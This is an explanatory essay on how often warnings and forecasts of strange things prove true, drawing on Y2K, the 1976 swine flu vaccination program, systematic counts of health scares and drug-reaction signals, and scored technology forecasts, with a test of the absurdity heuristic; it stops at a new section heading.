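A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits, so they could misread 2000 as 1900, a flaw known as the "Y2K bug". Some people predicted failures in banks, power grids and aircraft, and governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the bug had been a hoax, but programmers said their repairs had prevented the failures.

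The quiet New Year couldn't settle whether the danger had been real. Suppose it was real, and that the chance of avoiding a disaster was 95 percent with repairs but only 5 percent without them. If the danger was not real, nothing would have happened either way. By Bayes' rule, a quiet New Year after the repairs was therefore only weak evidence against the danger.

| | Chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio |
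|---|---|---|---|
| People made repairs | 95% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Nobody made repairs | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

A quiet New Year after successful repairs is almost no evidence against the Y2K warning. Without repairs, it would have cut the odds that the warning was true by a factor of twenty.

Testing the Y2K warnings requires looking at places that did little to prepare. Skeptics point out that Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States and had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. Some faults that programmers missed did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield got the ages of more than 150 pregnant women wrong, and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. The warning that unrepaired software would fail was true. People still dispute whether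 the failures would have added up to a disaster, but the more dramatic predictions were probably exaggerated.

Sometimes we can tell whether a warning was false or the response to it prevented the harm. In 1976, the United States vaccinated about 40 million people against an expected swine flu epidemic that never came. Countries that had not vaccinated escaped it too, so the warning was false. The ozone layer's recovery, by contrast, does not suggest that the danger was imaginary, because scientists measured the damage before governments stopped most production of CFCs.

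Successful prevention can make a false warning more convincing, as happened with the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Before the vaccine arrived in 1963, measles infected three to four million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500 of them. Forty years later, the vaccine had made the disease so rare that most parents in rich countries had never seen a case. When they heard frightening stories about autism, they had little direct evidence of the danger of measles to weigh against them.

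## What do systematic counts of warnings show?

People remember childbed fever and polywater because of how those stories ended, so a useful count needs a list of warnings compiled without regard to outcome, and a verdict on each one. Only a few researchers have attempted anything like this. The share of warnings they could confirm ranges from none to about three quarters, largely because they started from very different lists.

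### Thirty-one public alarms

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer at Syracuse University, looked for early signs that distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones. He studied 31 health warnings that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971, including warnings about fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Mazur could not pick cases to suit his argument because another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected them for a 1977 book. Scientists had also had at least thirty years to settle the disputes.

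According to the *Resources* review *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the book's warnings valid and 13 false. The valid share is 58 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41 to 74 percent.

He then compared the true warnings with the false ones. Warnings were more often true if the news came from a report of normal scientific research at a recognized institution than if it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. This makes sense on Hume's test, because a public worried about its food gives journalists and campaigners a reason to find another frightening story, true or not. Hype, which Mazur defined as unusual efforts to get a warning more coverage, made no difference.

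These hallmarks are plausible but weakly supported. Mazur found them by looking back over the same 31 cases, so they need a test on new ones. The result about hype is especially weak. Even if sources or journalists in general hyped 60 percent of false warnings and only 40 percent of true ones, a standard statistical test on 13 false warnings and 18 true ones would miss that difference about four times out of five. The hallmarks also have exceptions, such as the false warning about the MMR vaccine, which came from a London teaching hospital.

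Rachel Carson is an exception in the other direction. Her book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT and other pesticides, and did more than almost anything else to start the modern environmental movement. Yet Mazur's hallmarks would have counted against her warning on two grounds. She had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers also remembered a recent scare about weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur counts as false, and the true warning about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects.

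### Rules that critics called unnecessary

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, counted false alarms that governments had acted on. They wanted to test the criticism that the precautionary principle produces many needless rules. The principle is that governments should act against a suspected danger without waiting for proof. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a minor or nonexistent risk. Hansen and Tickner published an updated account in 2013.

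They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases passed. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
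| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power, where waste and cost also mattered |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

Hansen and his colleagues concluded that the fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution. The figure of 4 in 88 does not support so strong a conclusion. It is the share of critics' complaints that survived a strict test, not the share of warnings or regulations that were mistaken. It leaves out scares that led to no regulation, such as the one over MMR. The 32 undecided cases could also raise the figure considerably. Among the cases the researchers thought settled, 28 risks were real and 4 were not, so one in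 eight was a false alarm. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 88 complaints would have been right.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made the more basic objection that the researchers had labeled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence that the risks had harmed or could harm anyone. Their reasons, he argued, included that a company had contaminated its own product, or that nobody knew a safe level of exposure. They had also treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. A nonexistent risk could meet these criteria, so the researchers might have found few false positives because they could hardly have recognized one.

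In their 2013 account, Hansen and Tickner concede that such judgments are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They say they made their method transparent so that others could repeat it, and they remain confident that real false positives are rare. They add that some companies recruit experts to dismiss genuine risks as exaggerated, which would explain why so many complaints were wrong. But this does not answer Cox's objection to the criteria themselves, because anyone who repeated the analysis with the same criteria would get the same bias.

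Cox cannot be right about all 28 "real" risks, which include the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The researchers also made at least one mistake in the opposite direction when they put mad cow disease and its human form among the undecided cases, although the human form had already killed well over a hundred people in Britain.

Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as a source for eight of their 88 alleged false positives, but they agree that only one was false, a warning about a corn disease. They classify two others, mercury in fish and the flavoring monosodium glutamate, as real risks, and leave the cranberry scare undecided. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on who judges the warnings, even with decades of hindsight.

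### The swine flu program

The best-documented of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza. One died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

Scientists had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains of flu typically appeared at a low level late in one season and spread widely the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and the last three had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to another, dangerous strains came back after sixty or seventy years. As far as scientists knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

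David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for everyone in the country. A member of his advisory committee suggested making it but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Sencer and a few others rejected this during a break in the meeting because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some evidence for this, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the outbreaks began.

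In March President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. Some evidence against the danger was already emerging. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The program's scientists knew of the British results and continued.

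The epidemic never came. By the middle of December, officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the program after vaccinating about 40 million people. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the government, health authorities also steadily lost credibility.

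The decision was more defensible than the outcome suggests. The program cost about $225 million, including a little over $100 million in federal spending, about $24 million in state spending, and roughly $100 million that the government spent on lawsuits. The epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could have prevented all of that harm, the program was worth its price if the chance of an epidemic was above 3 to 6 percent. If it could have prevented only half, the chance had to be above 6 to 12 percent. These figures leave out deaths that the flu might have caused and those linked to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew.

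Storing the vaccine would still have deserved a proper discussion. Nobody could tell in March whether the virus would return, but by autumn there would have been several more months of evidence. Storage would have required almost as much spending on vaccine, but it would have exposed nobody to side effects unless an epidemic came.

The other three false positives did less damage:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, the southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight did return, but it was much milder, probably because of the weather.
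- In 1977 the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that the mechanism does not operate in people.
- In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe.

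None of these four warnings sounded bizarre. Government scientists or laboratory researchers raised each of them with ordinary evidence, so someone using the weirdness heuristic would have believed at least three. The possible exception is irradiated food, which alarmed many shoppers, but they found the technology strange rather than the warning.

### Drug reactions and cancer clusters

Public controversies and disputed regulations are a small and unusual sample of warnings. Medical records are more complete, because doctors and health departments also record warnings that never become public.

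Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, went back after eighteen years to check every first report of a suspected drug reaction that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Five of the 52 reports came from deliberate studies, and all five were right. The other 47 were anecdotes, often about a single patient, and Venning judged 35 of them (74 percent) clearly correct.

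That average combines two very different groups. In 28 of the anecdotes, the evidence was convincing at the time, such as a reaction that began immediately, came back when the patient took the drug again, or followed from the drug's known effects. The other 19 reports had no such evidence, and only 7 of them had found support by 1981. One of the seven reported that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks, a claim that took another thirteen years to become generally accepted.

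Venning's study suggests that a listener learns much more from asking what evidence comes with a warning than from asking who gave it. But he accepted the 28 convincing reports on their own evidence, without fully checking them against later research, so the study does not prove that his criteria predict the truth. He proposed testing the criteria on reports from the following years. The 12 unconfirmed reports are not necessarily false. Eight of them concerned reactions so rare that even a real one might not have shown up again.

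Most warnings about drugs get less attention than that. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by searching databases of patients' and doctors' reports. These searches compare how often a symptom appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others. Anyone can run hundreds of such comparisons in an afternoon, so some will look alarming by chance. Loke and his colleagues found no study that confirmed any of the 56. In an earlier study of 63 case reports, they had found that 52 still had not been investigated in detail about six years later, and that controlled studies supported only three.

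Official screening produces a very different figure. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the medical journal *BMJ*, covers the possible drug dangers that the FDA announced from 2008 through 2019. According to the medical news site HCPLive, there were 603. The FDA had resolved 413 by the end of 2021 and acted on 78 percent of those, usually by changing the drug's label. The 78 percent is the share of resolved warnings that led the FDA to act, which may differ from the share that were true. The FDA had also examined the reports before announcing them, while Loke's 56 came from researchers who did not have to convince a regulator.

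Health departments also investigate cancer clusters, places where residents believe unusually many people have cancer. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, asked every state for its investigations since 1990 and found 428, which covered 567 suspected excesses of particular cancers. Investigators confirmed a higher rate in 72 of these (13 percent). They linked three of these increases to a suspected environmental cause, with varying certainty, and found a clear cause in only one investigation.

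Residents who report a cluster are usually right that several of their neighbors have cancer. But cancer is common, and in a country with many thousands of neighborhoods, some will have far more cases than average by chance. People notice those neighborhoods and not the others. A single town also rarely has enough cases to reveal a modest effect, so an investigation that finds no cause does not show that there was none. Goodman and colleagues left out investigations that began with a known chemical spill, where a real cause was more likely.

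| Count | What was on the list | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 public health controversies | 58% true |
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 cases that critics called over-regulation | 32% real, 5% false, the rest undecided or outside the definition |
| Venning | 47 doctors' anecdotes in leading journals | 74% true |
| Loke and colleagues | 56 signals from databases | None confirmed, almost none tested |
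| Goodman and colleagues | 567 suspected cancer excesses | 13% had a higher rate, 0.5% had a suspected cause |

This table gives no single base rate for warnings, so a listener needs the rate for warnings that reached him the same way as the one he is considering.

### What publicity does to the count

Mazur's 58 percent is the easiest of these figures to misuse. His list contains only warnings that became famous, so it doesn't show that more than half of all alarming claims are true. A reviewer in the library magazine *Choice* pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of unhyped warnings that people ignored and that later proved true. Nobody has a list of obscure warnings that proved false either.

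Suppose people issue 1,000 strange warnings and 20 of them are true, a base rate of 2 percent. Suppose also that 60 percent of the true warnings get publicity, because evidence accumulates and scientists take them up, but only 1 percent of the false ones do, because the first journalist to hear most of them rejects them.

| | Publicized | Not publicized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 8 | 20 |
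| False | about 10 | about 970 | 980 |
| Total | about 22 | about 978 | 1,000 |

About 55 percent of the publicized warnings are true, close to Mazur's figure. But an unpublicized warning in a letter from a stranger has about a 1 in 120 chance of being true. Mazur's result is therefore compatible with 2 percent of all warnings being true.

It is compatible with many other base rates too. Bayes' rule shows how strongly publicity would have to favor true warnings to produce 18 true cases for every 13 false ones:

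| Share of all warnings that are true | How many times likelier a true warning must be to get publicity |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 58% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 |

The 2 percent case requires publicity to be extraordinarily good at picking out true claims, and research on newspapers makes that doubtful. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, started with 4,723 studies of possible links between diseases and risk factors such as smoking or particular genes. Newspapers had covered 156 of them. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of all the studies on a question, confirmed 49 percent of those 156.

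Newspapers covered 53 first studies of a link, and only 34 percent of those held up in later research. All 53 had found a link, and newspapers covered none of the 174 first studies that had found nothing. For risks that people cannot control, such as genes, newspapers were about ten times more likely to cover a first study than a later one, although the later studies they covered held up about twice as often. Newspapers ran 234 articles about 35 first findings that later research contradicted, but only four that told readers about a refutation.

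After a newspaper reports a warning, the warning has to survive months or years of attention from scientists, officials and opponents to become a national controversy, and then a researcher like Lawless has to consider it important enough to include. These later filters may select for true warnings much more strongly than journalists do. The base rate for all warnings is probably well below 58 percent, but Mazur's data don't show how far below.

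### Discoveries that scientists resisted

People who defend a strange claim often point out that scientists also resisted ideas that later won Nobel Prizes. The American sociologist Bernard Barber collected examples of such resistance in the journal *Science* in 1961, and argued that scientists resist discoveries for many of the same social reasons as everyone else. In one example, a committee of the British Association rejected a paper that was missing its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank. The committee changed its mind when it learned that the author was Lord Rayleigh, one of Britain's most eminent physicists. This is an unusually clean example of source strangeness because only the committee's knowledge of the source had changed.

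Juan Miguel Campanario, a Spanish researcher, later found 19 Nobel laureates whose discoveries had met resistance from other scientists, and 24 whose discoveries had met resistance from journal editors or referees. Both groups are a small minority of the more than 500 people who had won Nobel Prizes in the sciences by then, but he collected known cases rather than surveying every winner, so the true number is probably higher.

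Campanario and Acedo (2007), in *Rejecting highly cited papers*, tried to measure what share of highly cited scientists had met resistance to their work by writing to 815 of them. Of the 132 who answered, 47 reported no trouble with referees, editors or colleagues, so 85 (64 percent) had some. But 683 did not answer, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The true share among all 815 could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of those who didn't answer had trouble, to 94 percent, if all of them did.

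A likelihood ratio compares how often good ideas meet resistance with how often bad ideas do. These scientists had all succeeded, so even a perfect survey of them would provide only the first rate, and people whose ideas failed and were forgotten don't get surveyed. If referees objected to 64 percent of good papers and 95 percent of bad ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.67. Resistance would then be mild evidence against an idea, even though most great discoveries had met it. It would be a sign of greatness only if referees objected to good ideas more often than bad ones.

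Resistance to a finding is also a poor measure of how strange it seems. The objections that the surveyed scientists reported most often included that a finding was too small an advance, which is the opposite of calling it bizarre, and that it had no practical use.

### How to measure the effect of strangeness

None of these researchers recorded how strange the warnings sounded. Mazur came closest by recording who raised each alarm, but a citizens' group or a university laboratory can give either an ordinary warning or a bizarre one. The likelihood ratio of strangeness, which the question depends on, is therefore still unmeasured.

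Researchers could measure the heuristic's reliability, ideally starting with a complete list of warnings that arrive at one place, such as every suspected drug reaction reported to a regulator over ten years. As each warning came in, people with no stake in it would rate how strange it sounded, scoring the claim, the person and the group separately. They would have to do this before anyone knew the outcome, because a theory sounds less strange once it is known to be true. Few people today find the theory that mosquitoes spread yellow fever as strange as Finlay's colleagues did. Years later, experts who had not seen the ratings would decide which warnings were true, and the researchers would calculate the likelihood ratio.

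The study would have to be large. Suppose that 2 percent of warnings are true and that the rates of strangeness among true and false warnings match the first section's example, so the real likelihood ratio is 0.5. A list of 1,000 warnings would contain only 20 true ones, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.27 to 0.77. With 5,000 warnings and 100 true ones, the range would narrow to about 0.39 to 0.62. The researchers could save work by rating all the true warnings and only a random sample of the false ones, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on what share of warnings are true. They would need to keep the original text of every warning and rate the warnings afterwards without knowing which had turned out to be true.

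The hardest problem is that people investigate strange warnings less often. In that example, 20 of the 100 warnings are true. If experts investigate all 28 ordinary-sounding warnings but only a quarter of the 72 strange ones, they will confirm 12 ordinary dangers and 2 strange ones, and refute 16 warnings of each kind. Strange warnings then make up 14 percent of the confirmed dangers and 50 percent of the false alarms, for a likelihood ratio of 0.29 instead of 0.5. Strangeness would look like much stronger evidence against a warning than it is. To prevent this, the researchers would have to pick some warnings at random and pay for a proper investigation of each, however ridiculous it sounded.

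## How has the heuristic done on forecasts of new technology?

Many warnings depend on a forecast that some strange technology will work. Researchers have scored old technology forecasts more often than old warnings, and their scores offer a test of Yudkowsky's claim that calling future developments absurd has done worse than saying "I don't know". In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he argued that over the last few centuries the heuristic had ruled out what actually happened, so people would have done better to treat every outcome as equally likely.

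### Moonshine, flying machines and rockets

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made one of the best-known dismissals of a new technology. On September 11, 1933, he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report in *The Times* the next day and was annoyed by it. By his own account, he soon saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard didn't know of any such element, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. German chemists split uranium in 1938, and in Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first nuclear chain reaction.

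Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 that a flying machine able to carry a man would need some new metal or new force. In *The Independent* of October 22, 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, he added that such a machine could not stop in the air without falling.

On January 13, 1920, the New York Times ran an editorial titled "A Severe Strain on Credulity" about the American physicist Robert Goddard, who had suggested sending a rocket to the Moon. The writer thought a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard lacked "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". But a rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backward, and Goddard had already measured the thrust in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction on July 17, 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off.

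None of these men relied on strangeness alone. Rutherford knew that most protons fired at a target miss the nuclei, so the experiment uses far more energy than it releases. But he extended this conclusion to every other method, including neutrons, which a colleague in his laboratory had discovered the year before. Newcomb knew that as a machine grows, its weight increases faster than its wing area, but a faster machine gets more lift from the same wing. The Times writer appealed to a real law of physics but misunderstood it. An argument from a deep regularity is reliable only if the person making it understands how the regularity applies.

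A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that absurd-sounding things that later happened are a "highly self-selected sample". People quote Newcomb's doubts about flight because the Wrights flew, but they rarely quote those who laughed at forecasts that we would live in underwater cities or commute by helicopter. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives both forecasts as examples and accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic.

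### How bad would the heuristic have to be?

A logarithmic score gives a precise meaning to "worse than 'I don't know'". It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0. If a forecaster gives the same probability q to every forecast on a list, and a share f of them come true, then

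average score = f × ln(q) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

Suppose, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters did, that a listener gives every absurd claim a 1 percent chance and 10 percent of them come true. His average log score is −0.47, where closer to zero is better. A listener who gives every claim a 10 percent chance scores −0.33, and one who says 50 percent, which is what "I don't know" means for a yes-or-no question, scores −0.69. Saying 1 percent scores better than saying 50 percent unless more than about 15 percent of the claims come true.

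That threshold depends on what he means by "absurd":

| Chance he gives an "absurd" forecast | Share that must come true before 50% does better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |
| Zero | Any at all |

If "absurd" means impossible, Yudkowsky is right as soon as one absurd thing happens, because a forecast that gave it zero probability gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. If "absurd" means very unlikely, we can only settle the matter by counting how often things called absurd have happened.

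"I don't know" should also usually mean less than 50 percent for a detailed forecast, because the forecast is usually one of many things that might happen. Someone with no idea which of ten possibilities will occur should give each of them 10 percent. A listener who says 1 percent does worse than that person once about 4 percent of the forecasts come true.

### What counts as a hit

The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's sample remembered a list of predictions from 1900, "maybe half" of which were close. He may have meant the most famous one, *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (Watkins, 1900). John Elfreth Watkins, a civil engineer, interviewed scientists for the Ladies' Home Journal. He foresaw a man in the middle of the Atlantic talking to his wife in Chicago by wireless telephone. He also expected strawberries the size of apples, an alphabet without C, X or Q, and at least 350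 million people in America and its possessions (the 2000 census counted 281 million in the United States).

Mental Floss' *Fact Check* goes through 26 of Watkins's predictions one at a time, and *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas*, a post on a linguistics blog, judges him more successful than most science fiction. Such verdicts need care because writers may select the successes, as the title *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* suggests. Watkins is also one of the few forecasters still remembered. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) said he deserved to be, while most "are promptly forgotten".

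Systematic counts of how many technology forecasts came true usually use *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, because it lists 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized", and about 45 percent were. The experts gave high ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest ratings to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

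Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a stricter rule about dates to 32 forecasts from the same book. An event could miss its predicted date by at most 30 percent of the forecast's time span, so something that Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967 for 2000 had to arrive between about 1990 and 2010. Twelve of the 32 forecasts passed, as did 37 percent of the technology forecasts across 16 reports. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, an earlier study applied the same rule to other technology forecasts and found that only 14 percent of those looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which documents are chosen.

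Kott and Perconti's own assessment was more generous. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, drawn from five sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts and could give partial credit. A technology counted if any country had successfully tested a complete system, or if anybody was selling it or using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti describe the accuracy as "quite high".

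The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein give a larger sample. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how seriously to take long-range forecasts, including his own about AI. He had the firm Arb Research search about a third of the three writers' nonfiction for predictions. Arb left out their fiction because they were famous for it, not for making accurate predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky rated Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's close to useless and Clarke's somewhere in between.

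A software engineer who scored a different set of futurists the same year was much harsher. He took names from a list on Wikipedia, read their predictions literally, and counted near misses as misses. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. He also complained that Arb had marked several unfalsifiable passages as right, such as one saying that computers "may well" foster creativity. Kurzweil's accuracy is often given as 86 percent, but when volunteers scored his 1999 predictions about 2019, they called 52 percent flatly false.

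| Forecasts | What counted as true | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations*, in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* | At least partly right | About 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 forecasts | Average rating of "good" or better | 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 32 forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 38% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Right, leaving out unclear cases | 44% |
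| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Right, counting unclear cases as wrong | 37% |
| Kurzweil, 59 forecasts | Right exactly as worded | 7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the scoring rules and in whose forecasts people chose to score. A low score for the forecasts is also ambiguous evidence for the heuristic. If a technology arrives fifteen years late, a strict judge marks the forecast wrong, but anyone who called the idea absurd was wrong too.

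Someone who gave every forecast on Kahn and Wiener's list a 1 percent chance would have had an average log score of −2.08, far worse than the −0.69 for giving each one a 50 percent chance. Muehlhauser notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. If that means they gave each one a 90 percent chance, they scored −1.31, which is also worse than −0.69.

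### Did anyone record how absurd a forecast sounded?

These lists mix strange forecasts with dull ones, and Yudkowsky's claim is only about the strange ones. Watkins opened his article by warning that his prophecies "will seem strange, almost impossible", but he didn't say which were the strangest. Albright's scale includes a grade for absurdity, "What were they thinking?", but judges could give it only to failed forecasts. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how surprising each one was at the time.

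Arb came closest. Its scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. A 4 meant "above trend, or oddly detailed". Adding up Karnofsky's figures for predictions at least thirty years ahead gives this comparison:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 25 | 37 | 40% |
| Difficulty 1 to 3 | 146 | 181 | 45% |

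About 15 percent of the true predictions were difficult, compared with 17 percent of the false ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.86, so difficulty is hardly any evidence against a forecast. With so few difficult predictions, the real ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4.

Someone who gave each of those 62 difficult predictions a 1 percent chance would have scored −1.86. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for them, and it would still hold if every unclear case had turned out wrong. But the writers' results differed widely. Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, slightly better than they did on their easier predictions, while Heinlein got 1 of 17. A listener who gave each of Heinlein's difficult predictions a 1 percent chance would have easily outscored one who said "I don't know", and the same is true for Kurzweil's predictions under the strict scoring.

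Difficulty is not quite the same as strangeness, because an unusually detailed forecast can describe something ordinary. The scorers can also disagree. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. The scorers first rated this prediction as difficult, then changed their minds, and Karnofsky thinks their first rating was right. They also knew how the forecasts had turned out. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people would read books on a telephone screen and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Both must have sounded odd then, but only the second still does. If hindsight made the true predictions look easier than they were, the real likelihood ratio is higher than 0.86.

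The choice of forecasters, on the other hand, raises the success rate. Asimov and Clarke knew a lot of science, and they published what they found plausible. People also use the heuristic to judge announcements of perpetual motion machines, and if a count included those, far fewer than 40 percent of the strange forecasts would have come true. Yudkowsky's claim about the last few centuries is therefore unproven, and probably false if it covers everybody's forecasts. The narrower claim, that it is a mistake to give a strange forecast from someone who understands the subject a 1 percent chance, has some support.

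More recent work has not filled the gap. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to repeat part of the scoring on one newspaper article by Asimov. Seven of the ten matched predictions got the same score as Arb's, but Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring his results closer to Arb's. He did not try to rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder.

Another test of the heuristic is whether predictions that things will stay the same turn out to be more accurate than predictions of change. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, and expertise in the subject made no difference. This test is indirect,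 because people can predict the status quo without finding the alternative absurd. Still, if a sense of absurdity were a reliable guide, it should have given those who predicted no change some advantage.

### Never, or not yet

Calling a forecast absurd can mean that the technology is impossible, or only that it won't come soon or that nobody will want it. The difference matters because people seem to be worse at judging what is impossible. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post that offers impressions rather than a count, educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible. Futurists have judged feasibility better than educated opinion has, as long as they respected known physics, but they have often expected things too early.

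Mullins found that long-term forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late. But this finding leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, the ones that never come true, because they have no arrival date to compare with.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Albright found that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap between forecasts about information technology and those about weapons or vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to a sustained trend in computing, in which falling costs led to new uses. Someone hearing a strange forecast can check whether a similar trend supports it, although trends can stop.

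Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships. Inventors built them, but they never captured cities or sank navies, which some writers had expected them to do. A warning about a new technology has to be right about both the invention and the harm. The record gives little support to people who say the invention is impossible, and rather more to people who doubt the predicted effects.

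## What happens to the evidence when strange reports are ridiculed?

Counts of old warnings and forecasts include only claims that somebody was willing to put in writing, and ridicule makes fewer people willing. Witnesses who expect ridicule keep quiet, so the few reports that still arrive look like isolated oddities, which makes the next one easier to ridicule.

The sociologist Ron Westrum traced this loop through the eighteenth-century dispute over whether stones fall from the sky in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978). He was interested in reports from outside science, which reach scientists by routes they don't control, whereas Bernard Barber had written about scientists who resist other scientists' discoveries.

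### Stones from the sky

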